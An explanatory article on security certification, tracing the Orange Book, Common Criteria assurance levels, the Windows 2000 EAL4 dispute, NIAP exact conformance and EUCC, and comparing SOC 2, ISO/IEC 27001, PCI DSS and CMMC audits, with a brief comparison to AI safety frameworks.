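# Certifying how a system was built instead of how hard it is to break: assurance levels in computer security and AI safety

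## What certificates of process say, and why security has no agreed measure

Security certification means checking a computer product, or the organisation that runs it, against written security requirements and issuing a certificate if it meets them. Banks and governments buy a lot of certified equipment, largely because they have trouble judging security for themselves. A company choosing between two firewalls, which filter traffic between an internal network and the internet, can compare their prices and measure how much traffic each one handles per second. It has no comparable way to find out which one an intruder would find harder to break.

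The gap extends beyond firewalls. In The Record's *More of an art than a science*, Paul Rosenzweig, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, says there is no generally accepted way to measure cybersecurity, partly because software is so complex and skilled hackers can attack it in so many ways. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) gives performance and availability as examples of metrics that can distract from security simply because they are easy to obtain.

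The company lacks an outcome metric, which would measure the result itself, such as the effort an attacker needs or the harm that occurs. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that harms, from stolen money to compromised national security information, are the outcome metrics that should matter most to policymakers, but current figures do not show whether security is getting better or worse.

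A certificate supplies mostly process evidence, which is evidence about how people designed, built, documented and reviewed something. Both process evidence and outcome metrics can contribute to assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a system does what its makers claim. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a textbook chapter, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson defines assurance more numerically, as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. The estimate can draw on the development process and on who the developers are, but also on failure rates, breach reports and insurance claims. On this definition, process evidence is useful only as far as it helps to predict failures. The National Academies' *Summary of Closing Session* records a similar view among participants in a 2004 workshop on software certification. They broadly agreed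 that certifiers should look at the properties they want from software more than at how people built it, though some properties are not directly observable and may need secondary evidence.

Someone who asks whether a firewall is secure may be asking any of these questions:

- Which protections does it have? It might, for instance, require administrators to log in and keep a record of rejected connections.
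- How carefully did anyone check that those protections are present and work?
- How much attack will it withstand?

A specification sheet largely shows what protections a product has, and an evaluator can grade how closely the product was examined, using records such as test reports and design documents. Resistance to attack does not follow from either the protections or the scrutiny. A firewall with few features and simple code may withstand attack longer than one with many features and extensive evaluation records.

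### Why resistance to attack is hard to measure

To call a system secure is to predict that certain things will never happen to it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a single break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because even a weak system can go years without a break-in if nobody attacks it. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password may have been good, or it may have been bad and nobody had tried to guess it.

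The same asymmetry applies to rules about systems. One successful attack on a system with a given control refutes the claim that the control is sufficient for security, but only a secure system without the control could refute the claim that it is necessary, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore add requirements to a checklist, while no evidence can show that one is unnecessary. Requirements that are sensible individually can be impossible to meet together. For example, a user who keeps a different random password for each of 100 accounts, at 40 bits each, has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising π to 1,362 places.

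Even the weaker claim that a control improves security is hard to disprove. If a researcher finds the same rate of break-ins at organisations with and without the control, its advocates can reply that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference on voyages where the ship stays afloat. They can also reply that attackers happened to have an easier way in, or that the sample was too small. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, detecting the effect of a countermeasure would probably take data on millions of users over several years. Any of these replies may be true. Herley proposes that advocates state the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference under those conditions counts against it.

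An evaluator can also draw up a list of goals and check whether a system meets them, which is easier than determining whether it belongs to Y because people can observe the result. Certification schemes work this way, but a system can meet every goal on the list and still fall to an attack that the list's compilers never considered. Defining security as a number has the same problem. A cracking tool can establish how many guesses a password survives, but that figure measures only resistance to guessing, and an attacker may record the user's keystrokes instead.

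This argument rules out unqualified claims that a system is secure, but not all measurement. Somebody can still check a narrower claim, such as "two testers with these tools failed to get in within a month". It is uncertain how much that result implies about the next attacker, who may bring something new. *Assurance and Sustainability* gives an example from locksmithing. Around 2000, a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but set no requirement for bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to jolt the pins. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat, so a certificate from 2000 gave less assurance even though the lock had not changed.

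Mathematical proof has a related problem, because a proof of security depends on assumptions about what an attacker can do. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, an earlier version of the same textbook chapter, Anderson mentions the many cryptographic algorithms and protocols that researchers proved secure and attackers later broke, generally because an assumption was unrealistic or had become so.

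The number of known flaws in a product depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how many flaws it contains. A popular firewall that hundreds of researchers study may have more published flaws than an obscure one that nobody has examined. The count also depends on who is looking, since academics usually publish the attacks they find and government scientists usually do not. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes fault injection, which is one way to correct for the effort of the search. Suppose developers plant 100 errors in the code at random, and a tester finds 70 of them along with 70 that nobody planted. The tester seems to catch about 70% of the errors, so the product probably began with about 100 of its own, of which about 30 remain. This estimate assumes that the unknown errors resemble the known ones, and Anderson warns that reality is almost always worse. Even if the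 figure of 30 were correct, the buyer would not know how long an attacker needs to find one of those errors.

The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* observes that without an agreed measure of security, incentives are hard to design, and a vendor that spends money on stronger security may lose to one that spends it on advertising. Economists call this a market for lemons. Governments met this problem early, when they bought computers for classified work.

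### From the Ware report to Common Criteria

By the late 1960s US defence agencies were moving from computers that ran batches of jobs in locked vaults to machines that many people used at once from remote terminals, so a locked door no longer kept users without clearance away from secret files. In October 1967 the Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force on the problem, chaired by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), stayed classified until 1975.

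The task force recommended that no system handle classified information until experts had measured, tested and evaluated its safeguards. It suggested that evaluators list every hardware and software element that had a security function and estimate the probability that each function failed. They would then use those estimates to derive the overall probability of a failure that exposed classified information, which would have been an outcome metric. The task force also conceded that it was almost impossible to identify every way a system could fail. Later schemes kept the inspections but replaced the probability with a grade.

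For most of the 1970s the military funded research projects and contractors to develop secure operating systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how officials then decided to evaluate commercial vendors' products instead. A new centre at the National Security Agency issued the evaluation criteria in August 1983, nicknamed the Orange Book for the colour of their cover. The Department of Defense (1985) made them a mandatory standard for its own agencies and described them as a "metric" for the degree of trust a user could place in a system.

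The scale had four divisions and seven classes. D meant minimal protection. In C1 and C2, users could decide who had access to their files. In B1, B2 and B3, the system also enforced labels such as Secret, whatever the users wanted, with stricter demands at each step. A1, the highest class, required a verified design. Each class combined requirements for security features with requirements for assurance, meaning scrutiny of the system, but none measured how much effort a break-in would take.

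A draft of the criteria had named IBM's access control product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it earned only C1. The available documents contain no reason for the grade. Discussion at the time centred on RACF's lack of a control that stops newly created files from exposing data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much. A competing product, ACF2, had it and earned C2. If the missing control was the reason, the grades reflected a real difference in features but didn't show which product was easier to break.

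The American programme was open only to US vendors, and other governments wrote their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly developed the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, which the European Commission published in 1991. Canada published its criteria in 1993. Vendors that sold on both sides of the Atlantic faced two evaluations of the same product. According to NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the US standards institute, the seven government organisations behind the North American and European schemes began working together in June 1993 to develop Common Criteria. Six of the seven signed an arrangement in October 1998 to accept one another's certificates, and Common Criteria became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

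Common Criteria lists security functions and assurance requirements in separate catalogues, whereas the Orange Book bundled them. The grade that vendors advertise, the evaluation assurance level (EAL), covers only assurance. It runs from 1 to 7 and indicates how deeply an evaluator examined the product. A buyer who sees EAL4 on a firewall's data sheet has to look elsewhere to learn what protections the firewall provides.

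In 1970, Ware's task force wanted certification of the design, then of each installation, then again after major changes or malfunctions. By 1999, the later stages had also been dropped. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, class both the Orange Book and Common Criteria as design certification only. An evaluator may establish that a firewall can enforce a rule without learning whether any particular customer has configured it to do so.

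### Kinds of certificate, and disagreement about their worth

Common Criteria is a form of product evaluation. The vendor writes a security target, a document stating what the laboratory will evaluate and which claims it will check. The target may follow a protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one category of product, such as firewalls.

In a compliance audit, the auditor instead examines an organisation, checking that it has and follows a specified set of controls, such as those the payment card industry imposes on companies that handle card data.

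A maturity model grades how established an organisation's practices are. The Capability Maturity Model, from Carnegie Mellon University, places software teams at one of five levels, from "initial" to "optimizing".

Specialists disagree about how much a certificate of process shows about security. Some would certify the process because they consider careful development the best available sign of a secure result. Others distrust the certificate because a vendor can learn to produce the paperwork without making the product secure. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) records a general version of this worry: "If you want A and measure B, you will get B." A third group would measure the effort an attack takes, for example by its attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs.

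AI developers now produce documents that resemble process evidence. An AI safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. A documented training procedure is a published account of how the developer trained a model and what behaviour it intended. One proposal would also grade audits of AI developers by how much confidence they give, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from 1 to 4. A regulator can learn from these documents how a company went about its work, but it is less clear how much they show about what the model will do, or whether they share the weaknesses of security certificates.

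## How a Common Criteria evaluation assigns an assurance level

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a vendor applies for a certificate and pays for the work, a laboratory examines the product, and a government agency, known as the national scheme, reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate. *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), records the certification of a smart card chip from the German manufacturer Infineon. Infineon applied, and the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik finished its evaluation on 25 March 2026. On 27 April, BSI, which runs the German scheme, issued a certificate at EAL5 with some additional requirements.

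### From application to certificate

The vendor begins by writing the security target. According to *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024), a set of slides from the evaluation laboratory atsec, this document describes the product, the configurations the certificate should cover, the threats the product should counter and the conditions it depends on, such as a locked server room. It then lists the security functions the vendor has selected from the standard's catalogue, explains how the product provides them and states which assurance level the vendor wants.

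The vendor also draws a boundary around the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. The laboratory relies on assumptions about everything outside that boundary. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at a US laboratory, gives the example in *SoK* of a vendor that leaves authentication to the customer's directory server. The laboratory then assumes that the directory checks users properly. Each such decision may be reasonable, but enough of them can leave an evaluation covering little that matters, and a product can earn a certificate even though nobody examined its most popular features.

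Infineon put the chip's hardware, its firmware and several optional cryptographic libraries inside the boundary. The operating system and applications that card manufacturers load onto the chip are outside it, so BSI lists duties for their developers, such as handling cryptographic keys properly.

The laboratory checks the vendor's documents and sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions. If the instructions are good, they produce the evaluated configuration, the exact settings to which the results will apply. Many of the tests then try to make the product fail. Patel explains that if a router is supposed to reject forged digital certificates, the evaluator builds a broken chain of certificates and watches the network traffic to see whether the router rejects it for the right reason.

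TÜV repeated some of Infineon's tests, added its own and covered every chip configuration that the certificate would include. It also tried to break the chip, partly in Infineon's test environment, and none of its attacks within a "high" attack potential succeeded. It reused some results from the chip's previous certification in 2024. The evaluation did not cover the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. BSI comments on them separately and marks some, including Triple DES, as below a security level of 120 bits, meaning an attacker would need fewer than about 2<sup>120</sup> operations to break them. It tells customers to check whether those algorithms suit the intended use.

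The laboratory sends its findings to the scheme in an evaluation technical report. BSI monitors each evaluation so that laboratories apply the criteria consistently. Once satisfied, the scheme publishes the security target and a shorter certification report. It does not publish the technical report, so buyers do not see the most detailed evidence.

BSI's certificate covers only the named version of the chip, and only if customers follow the guidance on configuring and operating it. The certificate expires after five years, and BSI recommends reassessing the chip regularly, for example every year, because attack methods improve. BSI states that it does not guarantee or endorse the product. In an interview for *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, says a certified product meets "the criteria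 the vendor claimed, within the scope that was defined".

A certificate covers a single version of a product, so a version that fixes a flaw is not automatically certified. In May 2026 Canada's Cyber Centre, which runs the Canadian scheme, told users of a certified version of Citrix NetScaler, a networking product, to install a newer build because of a vulnerability, and added that the newer build had no certificate. In July it published a similar notice about a Cisco router. Customers must then choose between the certified version and the repaired one. A scheme can extend a certificate to cover an update, but according to Patel this takes longer than issuing patches.

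### What the seven levels add

Common Criteria (2022), the current edition of the standard, defines each level as a package of requirements. Each package builds on the one below it by adding requirements or replacing some with stricter versions. The last column of the table gives the strength of attacker the product must resist when the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities.

| Level | Official name | What it adds | Attack potential |
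|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its specification, reads the user guidance and searches public sources for known vulnerabilities. It can do this without the developer's help. | None stated |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design description and its own test results. The laboratory confirms a sample of the results and analyses the design for vulnerabilities. | Basic |
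| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The developer tests the security functions more completely and protects the product from tampering during development. | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The developer supplies a more detailed design and the source code (or hardware equivalent) of the security functions. The laboratory examines a subset of the code. | Enhanced-basic |
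| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a semi-formal notation and gives the product a well-structured, modular architecture. | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | The developer writes a formal model of selected security policies and keeps the design layered and simple. | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer adds a formal presentation of the high-level design. The laboratory confirms all the developer's test results instead of a sample. | High |

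EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor can probably afford for an existing product. At EAL5 and above, the developer usually has to plan for the level from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow set of security functions that can be analysed formally.

A vendor can also augment a level by meeting individual requirements from outside the package, and vendors often advertise this with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". A common addition is flaw remediation, a set of procedures for handling security flaws that people report after the product is on sale. None of the seven levels includes these procedures, so a plain EAL7 certificate would not show that the vendor has them.

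The requirements fall into classes according to what the laboratory examines. One class covers the security target, which the laboratory must check before relying on it. The other five cover life-cycle support, development, guidance, tests and vulnerability assessment.

Under life-cycle support, the laboratory checks how the developer tracks versions, secures its development sites and delivers the product. This evidence is entirely about process and does not show how the product behaves. However, without reliable version tracking and delivery, a customer could not be sure of receiving the product that the laboratory tested.

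The development class covers design documents, from a description of the product's interfaces at EAL1 to source code at EAL4 and formal models at EAL6. These documents concern the product more than the developer's practices, but all except the source code are the developer's own account of it. The guidance class covers the manuals for installing and using the product. The evaluator reads the manuals and follows them to put the product into its evaluated configuration.

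In the tests class, the developer's records of its own testing are process evidence, while the laboratory's tests examine the product directly. In vulnerability assessment, the evaluator also examines the product, looking for weaknesses and trying to exploit them. This is the part of Common Criteria closest to an outcome metric, since the result depends on whether attacks up to a certain difficulty succeed.

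Some of these classes grow faster than others as the level rises. The requirements for guidance are identical at all seven levels, and the requirement for the laboratory's own functional testing stays the same from EAL2 to EAL6. The development class grows from one kind of evidence at EAL1 to six at EAL7. Of the seven requirements that are new or stricter at EAL4 than at EAL3, three concern design and code, three concern the life cycle, and one concerns vulnerability analysis. A vendor that moves up a level therefore mostly supplies more evidence about how it designed and built the product, although at EAL4, EAL5 and EAL6 the product also faces a stronger attacker than at the level below.

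Persson notes that almost every assurance requirement calls for documentation, and that the time and effort go into meeting these requirements. He also points out that EAL1 to EAL4 contain no requirements for the design itself. At EAL4, a developer has to describe the product's internal structure, but that structure doesn't have to be good for security. Design requirements begin at EAL5.

### Why the same level can cover different protections

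The vendor chooses which claims the laboratory checks. Infineon's chip has to resist people who probe it physically or try to read cryptographic keys from signals it leaks. An operating system with the same EAL5 rating might only have to check passwords, control access to files and keep a log.

The difference can be as large between products of the same type. Suppose two vendors each obtain EAL4 for a firewall. One includes remote administration and encrypted connections in its security target, while the other includes only the rules that filter traffic. The laboratory may have worked equally hard on both, but the second firewall's certificate provides no assurance that an intruder can't get in through its remote administration page.

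In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, an operating systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, illustrates this with a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could build software that very reliably paints it red and have it evaluated at EAL4. The customer would then have good reason to trust that the screen will be red. Shapiro concludes that a level is useful only together with the requirements the product was evaluated against. If two products meet the same protection profile and the profile suits the buyer, the one with the higher level is the better choice on this evidence. Buyers cannot use the levels to rank products that do not share a profile.

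### The Windows 2000 certificate

Shapiro was writing about the certification of Windows 2000, which Microsoft (2002) announced on 29 October of that year. Windows 2000 had reached EAL4, augmented with flaw remediation, after what the company called a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". Microsoft credited the laboratory, SAIC, with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". It also quoted John Pescatore, a Gartner analyst, who thought certification at such levels should be a top criterion for all software purchases.

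The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), was more reserved. Its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) disclaims any government endorsement or warranty. The report names the versions that SAIC evaluated, which were Windows 2000 Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch. It also names the protection profile that Windows 2000 met, which Microsoft's announcement did not mention.

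The National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) to replace class C2 of the Orange Book. The profile is meant for organisations with well-managed users who are not hostile. It offers protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security, and NSA states that it is unsuitable against "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers". It assumes that administrators are competent and follow their instructions, and that every other system the product communicates with is under the same management and the same security rules. Hardly any computer on the internet could satisfy the second assumption. The profile lists no threats, because NSA derived its requirements from Defense Department policies on who may see which information.

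NSA expects users to cooperate, whereas NIAP warns that they may try to bypass security controls or exceed their authorisations, even though it calls the environment "relatively benign". The two descriptions are compatible if the attempts are casual, such as an employee trying to open a colleague's files, and neither covers a professional attacker from outside.

Within these limits, SAIC installed Windows 2000 in five configurations, including a domain controller (the server that manages logins for a network) and a stand-alone workstation. It ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on every configuration, but each manual test on only one. It also wrote tests for areas that Microsoft's own had missed or covered poorly.

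Read literally, the profile would still have disqualified Windows 2000 on two points. The profile required both a way to search the log of security events and a filter for choosing which events to record. Windows 2000 had only the search. NIAP decided that the authors had meant either one to be enough but had no way to write "either/or" in the Common Criteria format. The profile's revision history records that NSA added both methods and does not call them alternatives, so it neither supports this reading nor rules it out.

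The profile also required tests of the underlying machine that the security functions depend on. Microsoft and SAIC argued that the hardware was inside the boundary, so there was no separate underlying machine to test. NIAP agreed after "considerable discussion", so a wider boundary, which might be expected to add work, removed a requirement. NIAP explained both decisions in an appendix to its report, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" would have had no reason to look there.

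Shapiro's essay criticizes the certificate on two grounds. The first is the profile, which he paraphrases as advice to customers, "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". In his view, a rigorous government process had confirmed that Windows was inadequate. He concedes that this was the most complete operating-system profile then available, and that Linux and other commercial Unix-like systems were no better in this respect, though they resisted break-ins better. He also had a rival to promote, a research operating system called EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7 eventually.

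He also objects that EAL4 measures paperwork, and claims that evaluators at that level do not have to examine the software at all. He compares it to a financial audit in which the auditor checks that all the documents are there but never checks the numbers.

Jarvis (2004) replies in a blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, that this is false. The evaluation methodology of the time required evaluators to examine a sample of the source code at EAL4 and to keep sampling if the first sample raised concerns. They also had to run independent tests, visit the development site and do their own vulnerability analysis. That analysis did involve the software, though it only had to show resistance to attackers with a "low" attack potential, which is a weak requirement for an operating system.

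Shapiro's own comments elsewhere support Jarvis on this point. In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 "significant and meaningful" because evaluators at EAL4 examine the design documents and check whether those documents address the profile's requirements. He still complained of "grade inflation" in the standard's vocabulary. When NSA described the risk to a system as "moderate", he advised people to read it as "low", since the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet.

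In another message that day, Shapiro wondered how Windows 2000 could have received EAL4, since he understood EAL3 to be the highest level the profile could support, but he warned readers that he might have misunderstood. The profile's introduction gives EAL3 as the assurance level without calling it a maximum. Each level builds on the one below, so an evaluation at EAL4 also covers what EAL3 requires. Microsoft could therefore combine a fairly undemanding set of protections with a more thorough check of whether they were present.

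Jarvis has the stronger argument about what EAL4 requires. The rules called for a sample of the code, so Microsoft's word "exhaustive" overstated the requirement. It is hard to tell how deeply SAIC looked in practice. NIAP's report describes the functional tests at some length but gives no figure for how much code SAIC read and doesn't describe any attempts to break in. SAIC's test plan and part of its technical report are proprietary.

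The two critics hardly disagree about the profile. Jarvis accepts that it could not protect a computer connected to the internet and asks who ever said that it could. He recommends reading the security target, where buyers can check each protection they need, and he blames people who compare products by level alone. His criticism is partly fair, but Microsoft's announcement gave buyers the level and left out the profile and its assumptions. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), an article in a magazine for Microsoft specialists, describes the result more modestly, saying the certificate meant that Windows 2000 was "securable" rather than secure.

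The certificate also had a long validity period, even though it was tied to one service pack. The sec-certs database entry *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* lists its expiry date as September 2012, almost ten years after NIAP issued it.

### Exact conformance in the United States

The United States later gave up assurance levels. In October 2008, NIAP (2008) still accepted products for evaluation if they met either a US government protection profile or EAL4. From 2013 it no longer accepted evaluations based on levels, according to *niap certification vs eal certification for security testing*, a page from the equipment vendor Black Box. Black Box adds that levels had made products very difficult to compare, because they could differ both in the protections they claimed and in the level they reached. Another reason, according to the consultancy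 Corsec in *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, was that evaluations at higher levels had become expensive and slow because laboratories had to review so much evidence.

Under the replacement, called exact conformance, the vendor's security target must match a protection profile requirement for requirement. The vendor may choose between options only where the profile allows it. The profile comes with prescribed tests for each requirement, and the laboratory runs all of them. Two routers certified against the same version of a profile have therefore met the same basic requirements, which was not true of two routers at EAL4. The vendor also gets no credit for exceeding the profile. The current standard forbids augmenting a level in a security target that claims exact conformance, so a vendor could no longer do this as Microsoft did.

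NIAP also limits how narrowly vendors can draw the boundary. Its policy requires the profile to include the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed", so a firewall vendor would presumably find it hard to leave out traffic filtering. According to atsec's *understanding policy letter 12 core functionality*, NIAP may ask the vendor of a product with wireless networking why the evaluation left out the requirements for wireless clients.

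Patel explains that vulnerability analysis under these profiles consists of searching public sources for known flaws and testing whether the product has them, assuming an attacker of basic attack potential. EAL2 and EAL3 assume the same attacker, while EAL4 assumes a stronger one. A US buyer now learns more precisely which protections a laboratory checked, but the product may have been tested against a less capable attacker than under the old system. The scheme's director reported in *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) that the scheme covered more than 250 products in over 1,000 configurations by March 2025.

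### The 2022 revision

Exact conformance began as an addition to the standard. Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited, set out the rules for it and updated a 2017 version. The addenda also introduced optional requirements and requirements that apply only if the vendor makes a certain selection. These gave profile authors a formal way to offer choices, which NIAP had needed to provide by interpretation for Windows 2000.

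The November 2022 edition, CC:2022, made exact conformance part of the standard. It was the first major revision since 2017 and expanded the standard from three parts to five. Part 4 explains how to specify evaluation methods for particular kinds of product, such as routers, so that laboratories have detailed instructions to follow. Part 5 contains ready-made packages of requirements, and the seven assurance levels are now one family of packages among several. The standard therefore lets a scheme either grade how deeply a laboratory examined a product, as Germany does, or fix the requirements for each type of product, as the United States does.

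The move to the new edition has been slow. Canada required it from July 2024 for security targets that did not claim exact conformance. Products under exact conformance had to wait for rewritten profiles, and in October 2025 the Cyber Centre extended the deadline because these were late. An old profile now stays usable for six months after its successor appears, even if that is past the original deadline of 31 December 2025. According to the programme for ICMC, a cryptography conference, NIAP was still working on the conversion in April 2026 and was due to report its progress there (*NIAP Update*, 2026).

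### European assurance levels

The European Union's scheme, EUCC, keeps Common Criteria and adds a scale with two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on how demanding the vulnerability analysis was, which Common Criteria grades from 1 to 5. Under Article 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the scheme's legal basis, grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and grades 3 to 5 count as high.

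Without additions, EAL1 to EAL3 count as substantial under this rule, and EAL4 to EAL7 count as high. The European label depends on the class of requirements that deals most directly with attacks, so a vendor cannot raise it just by supplying better design documents or tightening its version control. The label "high" covers both a product that resisted enhanced-basic attacks and Infineon's chip, which underwent the strictest grade of analysis, so a buyer still has to look up the grade.

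Vendors have less freedom to choose their level. Under the regulation's recitals, they are expected to document the product's intended use and its risks so that the certifier can judge whether the level is appropriate. Normally, only national authorities may issue certificates at the high level, which is why BSI issued Infineon's.

The European rules also require Infineon to monitor the chip after certification, tell BSI about any vulnerabilities that come to light, and maintain procedures for handling them. The certificate runs until April 2031, and Infineon can renew it by having the chip certified again. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* revised the rules for keeping certificates current and for certifying a series of related products.

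The current international agreement on recognising certificates, which dates from 2014, covers the certificate for Infineon's chip only up to EAL2 plus flaw remediation. It does not require agencies outside Europe, such as those in Canada or Japan, to accept the additional scrutiny that took the chip from EAL2 to EAL5, including TÜV's attempts to break it with a high attack potential.

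## How compliance audits and maturity models rate an organisation

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product. That works for a smart card chip, but the developers of an online payroll service may change its software several times a day, and its security also depends on who can log in to the servers. Customers of such services usually ask for evidence about the company instead. Compliance audits and maturity models provide this evidence, but their results apply to an organisation or part of one, and a program it runs or sells may still have serious flaws.

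### What happens in a SOC 2 examination

Cloud hosts, payroll providers and other companies that handle data for businesses often commission a SOC 2 examination. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to an outside witness statement on the US Department of Labor's website, the examination can cover a whole service organisation or a segment of one, so a company can have a single division examined.

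Management first describes the system, including its software, staff, procedures and controls. It also decides which of five categories the examination will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 examination includes security, and the other four are optional, as the audit firm Tevora explains in *SOC 2 Updates* (2026). Management then signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitable.

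The AICPA publishes the criteria, but each company writes its own controls to meet them. One criterion, for example, covers limiting access to authorised users. A small company might meet it by having a manager review the list of accounts every quarter, while a large one might use software that removes access automatically. The AICPA also lists "points of focus" to consider under each criterion. The accounting firm Baker Tilly notes in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that a company's controls do not have to address every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion.

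An independent accountant then examines the description and the controls. In a Type I examination, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed as of one date. A Type II examination covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout it.

A control can fail on design even if staff carry it out perfectly. In *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2*, the accounting firm Keiter describes a company whose staff review a list meant to show everyone with access to a system. A programming error in the query behind the list leaves out vendors who have access, so even diligent staff will never notice a vendor who should have lost it.

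The accountant usually tests operation by taking a sample. Suppose a company promises to disable a departing employee's account within one working day, and 200 people left during the year. The accountant might select 25 of them and compare their leaving dates with the system's logs. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the accountant records two exceptions and decides whether they are serious enough to qualify the opinion.

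The report contains management's assertion, the accountant's opinion and, for Type II, the tests and their results. A favourable opinion means that the controls worked in all material respects, but there is no formal pass or fail. The accountant can give a favourable opinion despite some exceptions, which a customer who reads only the opinion will miss.

ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a public example from a British cloud provider. It covers only the controls relevant to security, from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. Availability is a separate category, so a customer who wanted to know whether the company's services would stay online would need other evidence.

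The accountant does not normally try to break in. One control that many companies list is an annual penetration test, in which hired specialists attack the system. The accountant can check that the test took place and that staff dealt with the findings. The report need not include how long the specialists took to get in, which would be closer to an outcome metric.

Under the AICPA's existing rules, management's description must cover known incidents that resulted from failed controls or that seriously breached the company's commitments to customers. But a company with poor monitoring may know of fewer incidents, and, as Herley argued about passwords, a year without incidents may only mean that nobody attacked.

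### ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the arrangements by which an organisation identifies its risks, decides what to do about them and reviews the results. Auditors assess an organisation against the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 and controls from the reference list in Annex A, according to the Control Institute's glossary entry *Audit Criteria*. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls. The organisation records which ones it has selected in a Statement of Applicability, where it must also justify leaving any out.

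An accredited certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks that the system works in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It shows that the organisation manages risk as the standard requires. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies can make very different decisions about the same threat.

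The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) gives the organisation less discretion. The major card companies set up a council to write it, and they impose it by contract on businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Many of its requirements are specific. Businesses must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of release, and those with systems exposed to the internet must generally have an approved vendor scan those systems every three months. Large merchants undergo a formal assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. To pass, a business must meet every applicable requirement at the time of the assessment.

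The standards differ in how they treat a company that takes 45 days to install critical patches. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would ask how the company assessed the risk and whether it met its own deadline. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant would also start from the company's own deadline, but could object that 45 days is too long to meet the criteria. A PCI DSS assessor would mark the patching requirement as not in place, unless the company had an approved alternative that gave equivalent protection.

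| | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The AICPA writes the criteria and the company writes its controls | An independent accountant | The controls were suitably designed on a date (Type I), and also worked over a period (Type II) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC write the standard and the organisation selects controls to suit its risks | An accredited certification body | The organisation has a working system for managing security risks |
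| PCI DSS | A council founded by the card companies | An assessor, or the business itself | The business had all applicable controls for card data in place when assessed |

PCI DSS comes closest to testing what an attacker would encounter, because it requires scans and penetration tests and sets some of the conditions for passing them. Its specific requirements also make companies easier to compare. But a fixed list can become outdated, and this one covers only the systems that handle card data or could affect their security. ISO/IEC 27001 can adapt to a new threat without a new edition, but only if the organisation recognises the threat.

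### Scoring a defence contractor under CMMC

The US Department of Defense rates compliance by numbered level in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. The programme covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as drawings of aircraft parts. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the current programme, requires some contractors to reach a particular level before they can win a contract. The department is phasing in this requirement over three years.

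Despite its name, CMMC now works mostly as a compliance audit. The first version, in 2020, also graded how well contractors had established their processes, but the department dropped those requirements when it redesigned the programme in 2021.

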